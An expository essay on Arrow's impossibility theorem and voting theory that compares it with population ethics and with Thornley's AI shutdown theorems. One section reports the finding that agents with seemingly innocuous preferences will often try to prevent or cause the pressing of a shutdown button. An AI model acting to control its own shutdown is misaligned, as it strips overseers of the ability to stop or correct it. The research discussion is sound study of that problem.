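# Choosing which axiom to give up: Arrow's theorem, population ethics and the AI shutdown theorems

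## What an impossibility theorem leaves open, and what Arrow proved

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing can satisfy every requirement on a list. The requirements, called axioms or conditions, usually look modest individually. In the best-known example, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet all five of his axioms. Philosophers have since proved similar theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Since 2015, AI safety researchers have added theorems about artificial agents that humans want to be able to switch off.

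An impossibility theorem proves that at least one axiom must be given up. Further study of the proof will not decide which one, because anyone can keep a favourite axiom by rejecting another. When the axioms are all attractive, people might choose based on intuitions about particular cases, evidence about how often the problem arises in practice, or a later theorem that makes one way out look worse. If nothing settles the choice, the field splits into camps.

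### Rankings, cycles and gaps

Arrow's theorem is about rankings. A ranking here is complete, meaning that for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. It is also transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Options may tie.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that majority voting can destroy transitivity even when every voter's own ranking is in perfect order. Three voters and three options are enough, as in the example near the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014):

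| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 put A above B. Voters 1 and 2 put B above C. Voters 2 and 3 put C above A. The group's majority preferences therefore form a circle, now known as a Condorcet cycle. Whatever the group picks, a majority would rather have something else, so the outcome depends on the order of voting. If the group votes on A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with A against C, the final winner is B. Arrow came to base his case for transitivity on this point, arguing in the 1963 edition of his book that transitivity makes a collective choice independent of the path taken to reach it.

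Completeness can also fail, and this is easy to confuse with a tie. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) uses the standard definitions. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. It is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a preferential gap if it weakly prefers neither. Either way it has no strict preference, so a single choice between X and Y will not reveal whether it is indifferent or has a gap, but slightly improving one option can.

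In a forum post that shares the paper's main title, *The shutdown problem*, Thornley gives everyday examples of a tie and a gap in preferences. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes, each holding three dollar bills, will take whichever one gains a fourth. Someone torn between careers as an accountant and a clown may well stay torn after the accountancy firm raises its salary offer a little. Completeness permits any number of ties but rules out gaps. This matters for AI because Thornley proposes deliberately building agents with gaps.

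### Arrow's five axioms

Condorcet had studied one voting method, while Arrow started with properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have them. In his framework, a finite number of people each have a complete and transitive ranking of the same options, and a rule turns any list of such rankings into a collective preference. The rule uses only the order of the options, not how strongly anyone feels about them.

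| Axiom | What it requires | A rule that breaks this axiom alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings | Majority voting, confined to combinations where it does yield a ranking |
| Complete and transitive group ranking | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Majority voting on each pair of options |
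| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers X to Y, society ranks X above Y | A fixed ranking that ignores the voters |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | Society's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two | The Borda count, which awards points for each place on a voter's list |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict preferences always become society's | Copying the ranking of one chosen person |

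Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule satisfies all five.

Unrestricted domain is a stronger condition than it seems, because the rule must work for every possible combination of voters' rankings. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three voters can produce 2,197 combinations. Arrow imposed the condition because a society may have to choose its rule before it knows what its members want. He saw little to discuss about weak Pareto, which he thought could be rejected only on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want".

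IIA is harder to grasp. Suppose the voters in Condorcet's example move only B on their lists, so that voter 1 now ranks the options BAC, voter 2 CAB and voter 3 BCA. No voter has changed their ranking of A against C, so under IIA society may not change its ranking of them either.

The name of the last axiom is a little misleading, since a dictator in Arrow's sense is anyone whose strict preferences always match society's, and need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-member committee that votes by majority. One member is a conformist who adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest, so he is always on the winning side and counts as a dictator. The oddity disappears when the domain is unrestricted, because a dictator must then prevail even when everybody else disagrees.

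### How the proof works

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defines a coalition of voters as decisive for X over Y if society ranks X above Y whenever every member does. By weak Pareto, the coalition of all voters is decisive for every pair of options. The proof then shows that some smaller coalition is also decisive, and then a still smaller one, until only one voter remains.

A preliminary step is to show that a coalition with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose a coalition gets its way on X over Y even when everybody else disagrees. Now suppose there is a third option, Z, and that the members rank X above Y above Z, while everybody else ranks Y above both X and Z. Society ranks X above Y because of the coalition, and Y above Z because everyone does, so by transitivity it ranks X above Z. We assumed nothing about how the others rank X against Z, and by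 IIA society's ranking of the two depends only on how individuals rank them. The coalition is therefore decisive for X over Z. Similar arguments extend its power to all the remaining pairs.

Suppose voters 1 and 2 are together decisive. In Condorcet's example, both rank B above C, so society does too. How does society rank A against C?

- If it puts A above C, voter 1 has prevailed alone, since voters 2 and 3 both prefer C.
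- If it does not, then by completeness C is at least as good as A. B is above C, so transitivity puts B above A. Only voter 2 prefers B to A, so voter 2 has prevailed alone.

Either way, one person has prevailed against everyone else on some pair, so by the spreading argument that person is decisive on every pair. A coalition of any size can be split in the same way, with its two parts taking the places of voters 1 and 2 and everyone outside it taking the place of voter 3. Because the number of voters is finite, repeated splitting ends with one person, who is a dictator. Unrestricted domain is easy to overlook here, but it permits every combination of rankings the argument uses, including Condorcet's.

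Arrow's theorem can be stated with either dictatorship or inconsistency as its conclusion. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, states it in the form the proof above suggests, that only a dictatorship would avoid inconsistency. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) instead assumes non-dictatorship and derives a failure of transitivity, so any rule that meets the other axioms must produce a cycle for some combination of rankings. The two statements are logically equivalent, but readers of Sen's version will probably think the theorem is about dictators, while readers of the other will think it is about the demand for a coherent ranking.

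### Three kinds of response

The proof cannot settle which axiom to give up, because for each axiom there is a rule that breaks it and keeps the other four, as the last column of the table of axioms shows. Some of these rules are dreadful, and nobody recommends a fixed ranking that ignores the voters, but rejecting them takes a judgment about what rules are for, which no proof supplies. Arrow himself called his axioms "value judgments" and accepted that some settings do not call for all of them.

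The political scientist William Riker and the economist Amartya Sen agreed on the theorem's mathematics but drew opposite lessons from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts. Riker took it as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. Sen took it to show that rankings carry too little information for good social decisions, and that a planner should also be able to compare how well off different people are.

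People respond to impossibility theorems in three broad ways. One is to restrict the cases, arguing that the combinations that cause trouble will not arise. For instance, if voters all place the options on the same left–right scale, and each likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite, an odd number of voters will never produce a majority cycle.

Other people drop an axiom or replace it with a weaker one, as supporters of the Borda count do with IIA. They can also reject an assumption that isn't listed as an axiom. Sen, for example, mainly objected to the assumption in Arrow's framework that comparing one person's wellbeing with another's is meaningless.

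One can also keep the reasoning and accept a result that most people find hard to believe. Riker did this with democracy. In population ethics, some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.

These kinds of response overlap. Restricting the cases formally means rejecting unrestricted domain, and a philosopher who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion rejects whichever axiom ruled it out. The division is still useful because each kind of response is judged differently. A restriction on cases depends on which cases actually occur. Judging a weakened axiom means asking how much harm its violations do, and judging an unwelcome conclusion means asking how far to trust the intuition against it.

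None of this makes an impossibility theorem a disaster for its field. Sen points out that a theorist who wants axioms to single out one procedure has to keep adding them until only one is left, and then one more axiom can leave none. In Kenneth May's theorem of 1952, exactly one procedure is left. For a choice between two options, May required a rule to handle every combination of votes, treat voters equally, treat the options equally and respond positively to changes in votes, and only majority rule meets all four requirements. Sen thinks that impossibility will always be close by in work of this kind, and that the argument should be about "the reach and reasonableness of the axioms".

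### The shutdown problem, and three questions for the comparison

AI safety researchers now face a choice of this form. Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing artificial agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursue goals competently. This is difficult because an agent can achieve many goals better by staying switched on. Thornley proved that agents whose preferences meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to control the button, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so. A designer who wants to be sure of avoiding this must therefore build an agent that violates at least one condition. For each condition, Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. A first look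 in 2024 found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. However, David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for catastrophic danger needs substantial further assumptions and evidence. He adds that the proposed technical solutions greatly reduce performance, and that better understanding how far agents resist shutdown would help to show whether that loss is justified.

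No published work seems to compare how people in the three fields choose which axiom to give up. The comparison here therefore relies on narrower links. For example, Thornley places the shutdown work in the tradition of deriving surprising conclusions from small sets of simple conditions, and hopes to find a set that implies shutdownability.

Arrow's axioms express values, whereas the conditions of a shutdown theorem describe an agent that engineers may or may not manage to build. Technical merit can therefore help decide which condition to give up in AI, which it may not have been able to do in ethics. Someone still has to judge how much usefulness is worth giving up for safety, and that is a value judgment.

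Three questions make the cases easier to compare. They come from no published source and are simply a device for this purpose.

The drawback of relaxing an axiom is only sometimes a measurable fact that all sides accept. Anyone can check that the Borda count violates IIA, and can count how often a third candidate alters its result in a given set of elections, but nobody can measure how repugnant the Repugnant Conclusion is.

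To judge whether facts determine which axiom people give up, we can check whether evidence or a later theorem changed anyone's choice. Agreement about a choice's drawbacks is weak evidence, because people can agree about them and still choose as before. A theorist who abandons a position because of a new result is much better evidence.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what is worth having. Two researchers who disagree about whether training can give an agent the intended preferences may be able to settle the matter by experiment. If they agree that it can, but disagree about whether the resulting agent is useful enough to be worth having, more experiments of the same kind will not help them much.

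## Limiting the preferences that voters may have

Domain restriction avoids Arrow's theorem by requiring a rule to work only for some patterns of individual preference. Arrow allowed for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people dividing a pie: if they care only about their own slices, it makes little sense to require a rule that also works when someone wants a smaller slice.

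A restriction on preferences must exclude the patterns that produce majority cycles, and assuming that voters are selfish does not do this. Suppose three selfish people vote on how to divide a pie. An even split between the first two loses to a division that gives the first person 60% and the third 40%, since both of them gain. That division loses to one that gives the second person 40% and the third 60%, which loses to the even split.

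### Preferences with a single peak

Limiting preferences to the left–right scale mentioned earlier does work, as the Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. Preferences that fit such a line are called single-peaked, and a voter's favourite option is the peak. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) point out in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* that any one person's ranking is single-peaked on some line, since we can set out the options in that person's order of preference. The condition is therefore restrictive only because it requires everyone to fit the same line.

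If five voters choosing a tax rate have peaks at 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9 per cent, the median peak is 4. The voters at 1, 3 and 4 prefer 4 to any higher rate, because the higher rate is further from their peaks in the same direction. The voters at 4, 7 and 9 prefer 4 to any lower rate for the same reason. So 4 beats every rival by at least three votes to two, which makes it a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others head to head. Black proved that with an odd number of voters the median voter's peak is always a Condorcet winner.

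There are no cycles among the other options either. Call any three of them Left, Middle and Right, after their places on the line, and suppose that no voter is indifferent between any two. Anyone who prefers Left to Middle has a peak to the left of Middle, and so must also prefer Middle to Right. If a majority prefers Left to Middle, that same majority puts Right last, so the group's ranking is Left, Middle, Right. Likewise, if a majority prefers Right to Middle, the group's ranking is Right, Middle, Left. If neither majority exists, Middle beats both of the others, so the three cannot form a cycle.

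When preferences are single-peaked, majority voting meets all of Arrow's axioms except unrestricted domain, as long as the same person is not always the median voter. It also gives voters no reason to lie. If the voter who wants 9 claims to want 20, the median is still 4, and if she claims to want 2, the median falls to 3, which she likes less.

Even numbers of voters cause a small problem. Suppose one voter ranks three options CAB and another ranks them BCA. Both rankings are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. Then A ties with B, and B ties with C, yet both voters prefer C to A, so the group's preferences are not transitive. The economist Hervé Moulin solved this by adding an imaginary voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the number of voters odd.

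Condorcet's three voters violate Black's condition however we order the options along a line, because one of them always ranks the middle option last. In 1966 Amartya Sen generalised the condition to what he called value restriction. Preferences are value-restricted if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks best, nobody ranks in the middle, or nobody ranks worst, ignoring voters who are indifferent among all three. If preferences are value-restricted and the number of remaining voters is odd for every such set, majority voting yields a transitive ranking.

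Single-peakedness is the case in which nobody ranks the middle option last. In another case, people either love or hate one of three politicians, so nobody ranks her second. Each voter prefers her to both rivals or prefers both rivals to her, so she beats both or loses to both, and there is no cycle. In Condorcet's example, each option comes first for one voter, second for another and last for the third, so the preferences are not value-restricted.

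### Voting on two issues at once

Black's result depends on the options lying along a single line. Suppose a committee of three is deciding how many millions to spend on schools and on roads. Voter A wants to spend 2 on each, B wants 8 on schools and 2 on roads, and C wants 2 on schools and 8 on roads. Each voter prefers the package closer to their ideal on a graph of the two budgets. The table shows a series of votes, starting from a package of 4 on each, and the squared distance from each package to each voter's ideal.

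| Schools, roads | A | B | C | Who prefers it to the package above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 8 | 20 | 20 | |
| 5, 5 | 18 | 18 | 18 | B and C |
| 0, 5 | 13 | 73 | 13 | A and C |
| 0, 0 | 8 | 68 | 68 | A and B |
| 9, 9 | 98 | 50 | 50 | B and C |

After four majority votes, the committee has reached a package that all three members like less than the one they started with. A unanimous fifth vote would return them to the first package, completing the cycle. Yet everyone's preferences are single-peaked on each issue separately. If the committee voted on the two budgets one at a time, it would choose the median, 2, for each, but B and C would both prefer 5 for each.

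The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a package can rarely withstand every challenge. Roughly speaking, each voter who wants to move it in some direction must be offset by another who wants to move it in exactly the opposite direction. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended this result to a continuous spread of voters and found that they must likewise balance in every direction.

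Without that balance, a series of majority votes over several dimensions can generally lead from almost any point to almost any other, as McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*. He assumed little more than that voters' preferences are continuous and that no two voters have the same preferences in the neighbourhood of any point. Whoever sets the agenda could therefore reach almost any outcome, including, as he noted, outcomes that are worse for everybody.

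An agenda-setter may find this harder in practice. Feld, Grofman and Miller showed in *Limits on Agenda Control* that moving a vote towards the centre of voters' ideals is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably end up near the middle. Political scientists disagreed about how much the instability results mattered. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) described some authors who thought the results ruled out a science of politics altogether, and others who were much less worried.

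### Does discussion bring preferences into line?

List and colleagues tested the idea, which goes back to Arrow, that discussion might make people's preferences more nearly single-peaked. For example, people who disagree about energy might come to see the choice as one between cheap and clean, with coal at one end, wind at the other and gas in between. They would still want different things, but would agree on where the options lie along that line.

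The data came from nine Deliberative Polls, which asked people to rank three to five options on a total of 13 issues, from electricity supply in Texas to the future of the British monarchy. Organisers interviewed a random sample of the public, sent them balanced briefing materials and invited them to a weekend of moderated small-group discussions and question sessions with experts and policy makers. At the end, participants answered the same questions again.

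List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one line. This share can't fall below a minimum that depends on the number of options. With strict rankings of three options, the minimum is two-thirds, because at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of the participants, and everyone else's rankings fit a line with that option in the middle. With four options, the minimum is a third.

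| How prominent the issues were | Number of issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The share rose most, from 51.5% to 80.3%, on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. The prominent issues all had only three options, which left the share less room to rise, but the pattern held after a rough adjustment for this. Agreement on first choices fell slightly on average, so participants were not simply coming round to the same opinion. On the ten issues where the surveys tested knowledge, the share rose by 14.7 percentage points among participants who knew more by the end and by 5.2 points among the rest.

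A before-and-after comparison cannot by itself show that discussion caused the change, but the New Haven poll included an experiment in which half the participants discussed tax sharing first and half discussed the local airport first. In both groups, most or all of the rise on tax sharing came while that group was discussing it.

This is decent evidence that discussion can bring preferences closer to a line, at least on issues people haven't already argued about at length. It's much weaker evidence that discussion prevents cycles, because on all 13 issues some option already beat or tied with every other before the weekend began. This held even for a Texas question with five options, where the best line fitted only 24% of participants. List and colleagues argue that deliberation protects against cycles that might otherwise have occurred, and in their simulations a Condorcet winner becomes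 more likely as more voters fit one line.

### How often real votes cycle

Most elections do not ask voters for a full ranking, but ranked-choice elections provide a good deal of data. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) looked for Condorcet winners in four large collections of this data.

| Votes | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.63% |
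| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.69% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 73.62% |

Of the 1,936 US, Scottish and Australian elections, 16 (about one in 120) had no Condorcet winner. One was a 2021 council election in a Minneapolis ward, where roughly 10,000 people voted. Head to head, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. Worlobah took the seat under the city's instant-runoff rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, Arab would have beaten every other candidate.

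The online polls look much worse, but many were small. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots, and ties are common in groups of that size. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a collection that also covers sources such as Formula 1 and the Tour de France. One option beat every other in 86% of cases, and in a further 8% one option never lost but tied at least once, which leaves about 6% with a cycle at the top. For rankings of cities, the corresponding figures are 37%, 28% and 35%. The low rate of cycles in political elections therefore does not hold for every kind of group ranking.

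For national politics, the best evidence comes from surveys. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the study converted these ratings into rankings. It found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and in all but one of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011, which also had a Condorcet winner once the responses were weighted to correct for under-represented groups of voters. The study found only five cycles among 8,099 sets of three options, including cycles lower down the rankings.

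Strict single-peakedness can't explain this, since almost every possible ranking turns up in a large electorate. The explanation seems to be that some rankings are much more common than others. In 2017, for instance, fewer than 20% of Dutch respondents ranked the centrist party D66 last among three leading parties, and about 80% had single-peaked preferences. Exceptions to single-peakedness are harmless if they are few enough or largely cancel out.

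Most of these electorates were not one-dimensional either, since Barbaro and Kurella needed two or three dimensions to summarise the ratings in 83% of the elections. These results do not refute McKelvey's theorem, because it concerns voters who can face any point in a space of policies, whereas these respondents rated at most nine parties or candidates. The surveys are good evidence about elections but much weaker evidence about legislatures whose members can keep proposing amendments.

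### Riker's challenge and Mackie's reply

Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem that populist democracy is impossible. He used "populism" to mean the view that voting reveals a popular will and that government ought to carry it out. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, quotes him as saying that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

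Part of Riker's case was that cycles are everywhere. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, traces this claim to calculations that treated every ranking as equally likely. On that assumption, a cycle becomes almost certain as the numbers of options and voters grow. Riker thought we rarely notice cycles because we rarely know voters' full rankings. Cycles were much rarer in later calculations, which allowed for indifference and for groups of like-minded voters.

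Still, Riker was right that an official result can hide a cycle. In Romania's 2009 presidential election, Traian Băsescu narrowly beat Mircea Geoană in the runoff. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that Warren Smith analysed polls matching the leading candidates in pairs and concluded that there was very probably at least one cycle, in which Crin Antonescu would have beaten Băsescu but lost to Geoană.

The political theorist Gerry Mackie wrote the book *Democracy Defended* in reply to Riker. In the chapter *New dimensions*, Mackie (2003) argues that cycles are improbable in theory and unimportant in practice, and that almost every published example of a political cycle is mistaken. One of Riker's examples was the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, a proposal to ban slavery in territory taken from Mexico. Mackie went back to the congressional record, concluded that Riker had misread a vote, and found no cycle.

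According to Mackie, Riker came to accept that cycles rarely arise naturally, but then argued that politicians create them on major issues by introducing new options. If so, the evidence changed Riker's view of the facts but not his conclusion about democracy. Mackie is describing an opponent, so his account should carry only moderate weight.

Riker also argued, without relying on cycles, that different reasonable methods can choose different winners from the same ballots. The 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, is an example. Todd and Volić report that Kurt Wright would have won under a simple count of first choices, Bob Kiss won under instant runoff, and Andy Montroll would have beaten each of the others head to head. Mackie's evidence that cycles are rare does not answer this argument. An article on the dispute, *Can populism be defended?*, similarly finds Mackie's case powerful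 against Riker's empirical claims but less convincing on why Riker might be wrong in theory.

The evidence on cycles matters to people choosing a voting method. Barbaro and Kurella note that Sen and the economist Eric Maskin have campaigned for elections that choose the Condorcet winner, and that one of the main objections is that there may be no such winner. Sen called for a broad empirical study of how often this happens. Someone who rejected these methods only because they expected frequent cycles now has good reason to change their mind.

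Even if everyone agrees that about one election in 120 lacks a Condorcet winner, they still have to decide whether a rule may fail in that one, and more data on how rare it is won't settle the question. A club could vote again, but a city has to fill the seat, so it needs a back-up procedure. On the Minneapolis ballots, three established procedures choose Worlobah, while Todd and Volić's proposed procedure chooses Arab. Whichever of them wins, a majority would have preferred another candidate. People writing a constitution may also want a rule that works for preferences nobody yet has, which was Arrow's reason for leaving the domain unrestricted. AI researchers face a similar choice over a proposal that assumes resisting shutdown almost always has some drawback for the agent. Experiments could show how often that is true, but researchers would still have to decide how many exceptions are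 acceptable.

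## Weakening independence, and how voting experts ranked the rules that result

In *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, Holliday and Kelley (2021) reject domain restriction as a way out for elections, since no constitution will make ballots count only if together they meet some mathematical condition. Weakening the Pareto axiom doesn't help much either. If we require only that, for any two options, some combination of votes puts the first above the second, IIA and a complete, transitive group ranking still lead to a dictator or an inverse dictator, whose strict preferences the group ranking always reverses. Many voting theorists have therefore given up IIA, but they disagree about what should replace it.

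### An election that violates independence

Suppose five voters rank three candidates under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third.

| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B wins by a point, although three of the five voters put A first. If C withdraws, the Borda count amounts to a majority vote between A and B, which A wins by three votes to two.

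IIA concerns changes in rankings rather than withdrawals, so the example needs a small change to show the violation. Suppose the two voters in the second row move C to the bottom, so that they rank the candidates B, A, C. A now has 8 points to B's 7, so the group's preference between A and B has reversed even though no voter has changed their own ranking of the two.

The other three voters could also change the result by lying. If two of them claim to rank C above B, A gets 6 points, B 5 and C 4, so their favourite, A, wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when people raised this problem with Borda, he indignantly replied that he intended his scheme for honest people. Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended the same method for electing Holy Roman Emperors in the 15th century, wanted voters to swear an oath and strip themselves of all sins beforehand.

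### What IIA was supposed to achieve

Arrow's arguments for IIA were rather weak. He imagined a candidate dying after the votes are in, and said the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But IIA compares elections in which people have different preferences, and a death changes only who is available. In the second edition of his book, he argued that society cannot observe preferences about options it cannot have. Mackie replied that this would not justify ignoring preferences about Ralph Nader when comparing George W. Bush with Al Gore in 2000. Nader was on the ballot, so voters' preferences about him were as observable as any others.

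Preventing spoilers is a better reason. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries.

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the Rubio supporters had ranked Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third, almost any rule would have put Kasich above Trump. IIA would then require Kasich to be above Trump in the original election too, because no voter's ranking of Kasich against Trump has changed.

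Maskin and supporters of Condorcet's approach both think IIA is stronger than it needs to be for this purpose. Maskin thinks it wrongly ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another, while some of Condorcet's supporters think it wrongly ignores whether the group's majorities form a cycle. A similar dispute could arise about Option Set Independence, the condition in one of Thornley's shutdown theorems that an agent's preference between two options must not depend on what else is available.

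### Counting the options in between

The simplest argument for the Borda count is that it uses more of the information on voters' ballots. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) points out that counting only first choices discards second and third choices, and that a series of pairwise votes discards information about the overall distribution of rankings.

Maskin makes the argument more precise by considering an observer who knows nothing in advance that distinguishes three options. If a voter ranks C between A and B, the observer should expect a larger gap in value between A and B than if the voter ranks C above or below both. Maskin therefore proposes a modified IIA: society must rank two options the same way in two elections if every voter ranks them the same way in both and places the same number of other options between them. This allows the reversal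 in the five-voter election, because C moved out from between B and A on two ballots. It still rules out plurality voting, because no voter ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump in either version of the primary.

Borda's rule then follows from some familiar requirements, as the five-voter election illustrates. Each voter has one of the three rankings from Condorcet's example (ABC, BCA and CAB).

- If a third of voters hold each ranking, A and B must tie. A rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally could put A above B only by also putting B above C and C above A, which is a cycle.
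- Voters with the rankings ABC and CAB both put A one place above B. Under modified IIA, we can exchange one of these rankings for the other without affecting how A compares with B. So A and B tie whenever exactly two-thirds of voters prefer A.
- If the rule responds positively to changes in votes, A ranks above B when the share preferring A is more than two-thirds, and below B when it is less.

In the five-voter election the share is 60%, so B must rank above A. The Borda count also ranks B above A, and for the same reason, because each voter who puts B two places above A cancels out two voters who put A one place above B.

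To cover every possible ranking, Maskin adds a technical continuity condition and a condition called ranking consistency. Ranking consistency requires that if several separate groups of voters would each produce the same strict ranking, its top option must also come top when the groups vote together. Only the Borda count satisfies the full list, and dropping any condition allows other rules. For example, instant runoff satisfies everything except modified IIA. Gendler constructed rules for three candidates that satisfy modified IIA and most of the other axioms but are far from the Borda count (*Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, 2024). Accepting modified IIA therefore doesn't by itself commit someone to the Borda count.

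### Discarding the weakest link in a cycle

In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020), Holliday and Pacuit object to IIA for a different reason. Consider two elections with three voters each.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First election | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| Second election | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B |

In both elections, voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B and voter 2 prefers B to A. In the first, A is the obvious winner. The second is Condorcet's cycle, where no candidate can fairly defeat another. IIA requires the same verdict on A and B in both elections. Holliday and Pacuit call this "The Fallacy of IIA", because a two-to-one majority may be enough for a defeat when the group's preferences are coherent but not when they form a cycle.

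They replace IIA with a weaker axiom, Coherent IIA. Suppose X defeats Y in one election. X must still defeat Y in a second election with the same votes on X against Y if the only differences are that some other candidates are missing or that some majorities between other pairs are smaller or gone. These changes can't create a new cycle or strengthen an old one. The Borda count violates Coherent IIA in the five-voter election, since B defeats A when C runs but loses to A when C doesn't.

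Of all the rules that satisfy Coherent IIA and five more standard axioms, one recognises the most defeats. It is Split Cycle, which Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, explain in two steps:

1. In each majority cycle, find the head-to-head win with the smallest margin, or all such wins if several tie for smallest.
2. After checking every cycle, discard those wins. The wins that remain count as defeats.

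Suppose A beats B by 1,000 votes, B beats C by 2,000 and C beats A by 3,000. Split Cycle discards A's win over B because it is the narrowest. The other two results stand, so B is the only undefeated candidate and wins. Among the three leading candidates in the Minneapolis council election, Split Cycle would discard Worlobah's narrow win over Arab and choose Arab. When there is no cycle, as in the five-voter election, Split Cycle discards nothing, and a candidate who beats everyone else always wins.

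At least one candidate is always undefeated, because every cycle loses a link. Sometimes several are undefeated, and the election then needs a tiebreaker. Split Cycle also doesn't always produce a full ranking, since A may defeat B and B defeat C without A defeating C. It therefore gives up both IIA and Arrow's demand for a complete and transitive ranking. Holliday and Pacuit show that neither change alone would be enough to escape theorems like Arrow's.

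Holliday and Kelley generalise the idea in their advantage-standard model. The advantage of X over Y depends only on how voters rank those two, which is the part of IIA they want to keep. The standard that this advantage must exceed depends on the rest of the election, much as whether someone counts as tall depends on who else is in the room. Under Split Cycle, the advantage is the margin of victory, and the standard is zero if X and Y share no cycle. Otherwise, we find the smallest margin in each cycle that contains them both, and the standard is the largest of these. In the last example, the standard is 1,000 votes for every pair, and only A's win over B fails to exceed it.

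The model also fits several other rules, including a version of Ranked Pairs, which accepts majority wins from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It does not fit Borda's rule. In the model, changing preferences about a third candidate can cancel a defeat but never reverse it, whereas the two voters reversed the Borda ranking of A and B by moving C.

### Borda against Condorcet

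Both camps accept all of this mathematics. They disagree most about whether a voter who ranks several candidates between two others should count for more when those two are compared.

Holliday and Pacuit argue that an earlier version of Maskin's modified IIA, and a similar condition from the mathematician Donald Saari, repeat the mistake of IIA once there are four candidates. In an example of the kind they have in mind, three voters rank the candidates ABCD and a fourth ranks them BCDA. There is no cycle, and A beats B by three to one. Now suppose the first three voters' rankings are ABCD, CDAB and DABC, while the fourth voter's stays the same. The result is a symmetrical cycle, so any fair rule must leave A and B level. But the first three voters still place A just above B, and the fourth still has C and D between B and A. Under the earlier version of modified IIA, A and B must therefore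 tie in the original election too, although three-quarters of the voters preferred A.

A supporter of Borda can accept this. The fourth voter put A three places below B, and each of the others put A only one place above, so A and B get equal scores. If the fourth voter had a fifth candidate to place between them, B would win. Supporters of Condorcet find that absurd, particularly as the fourth voter may have put those candidates there on purpose. The result may be reasonable if positions measure strength of feeling, but the ballots don't show whether they do.

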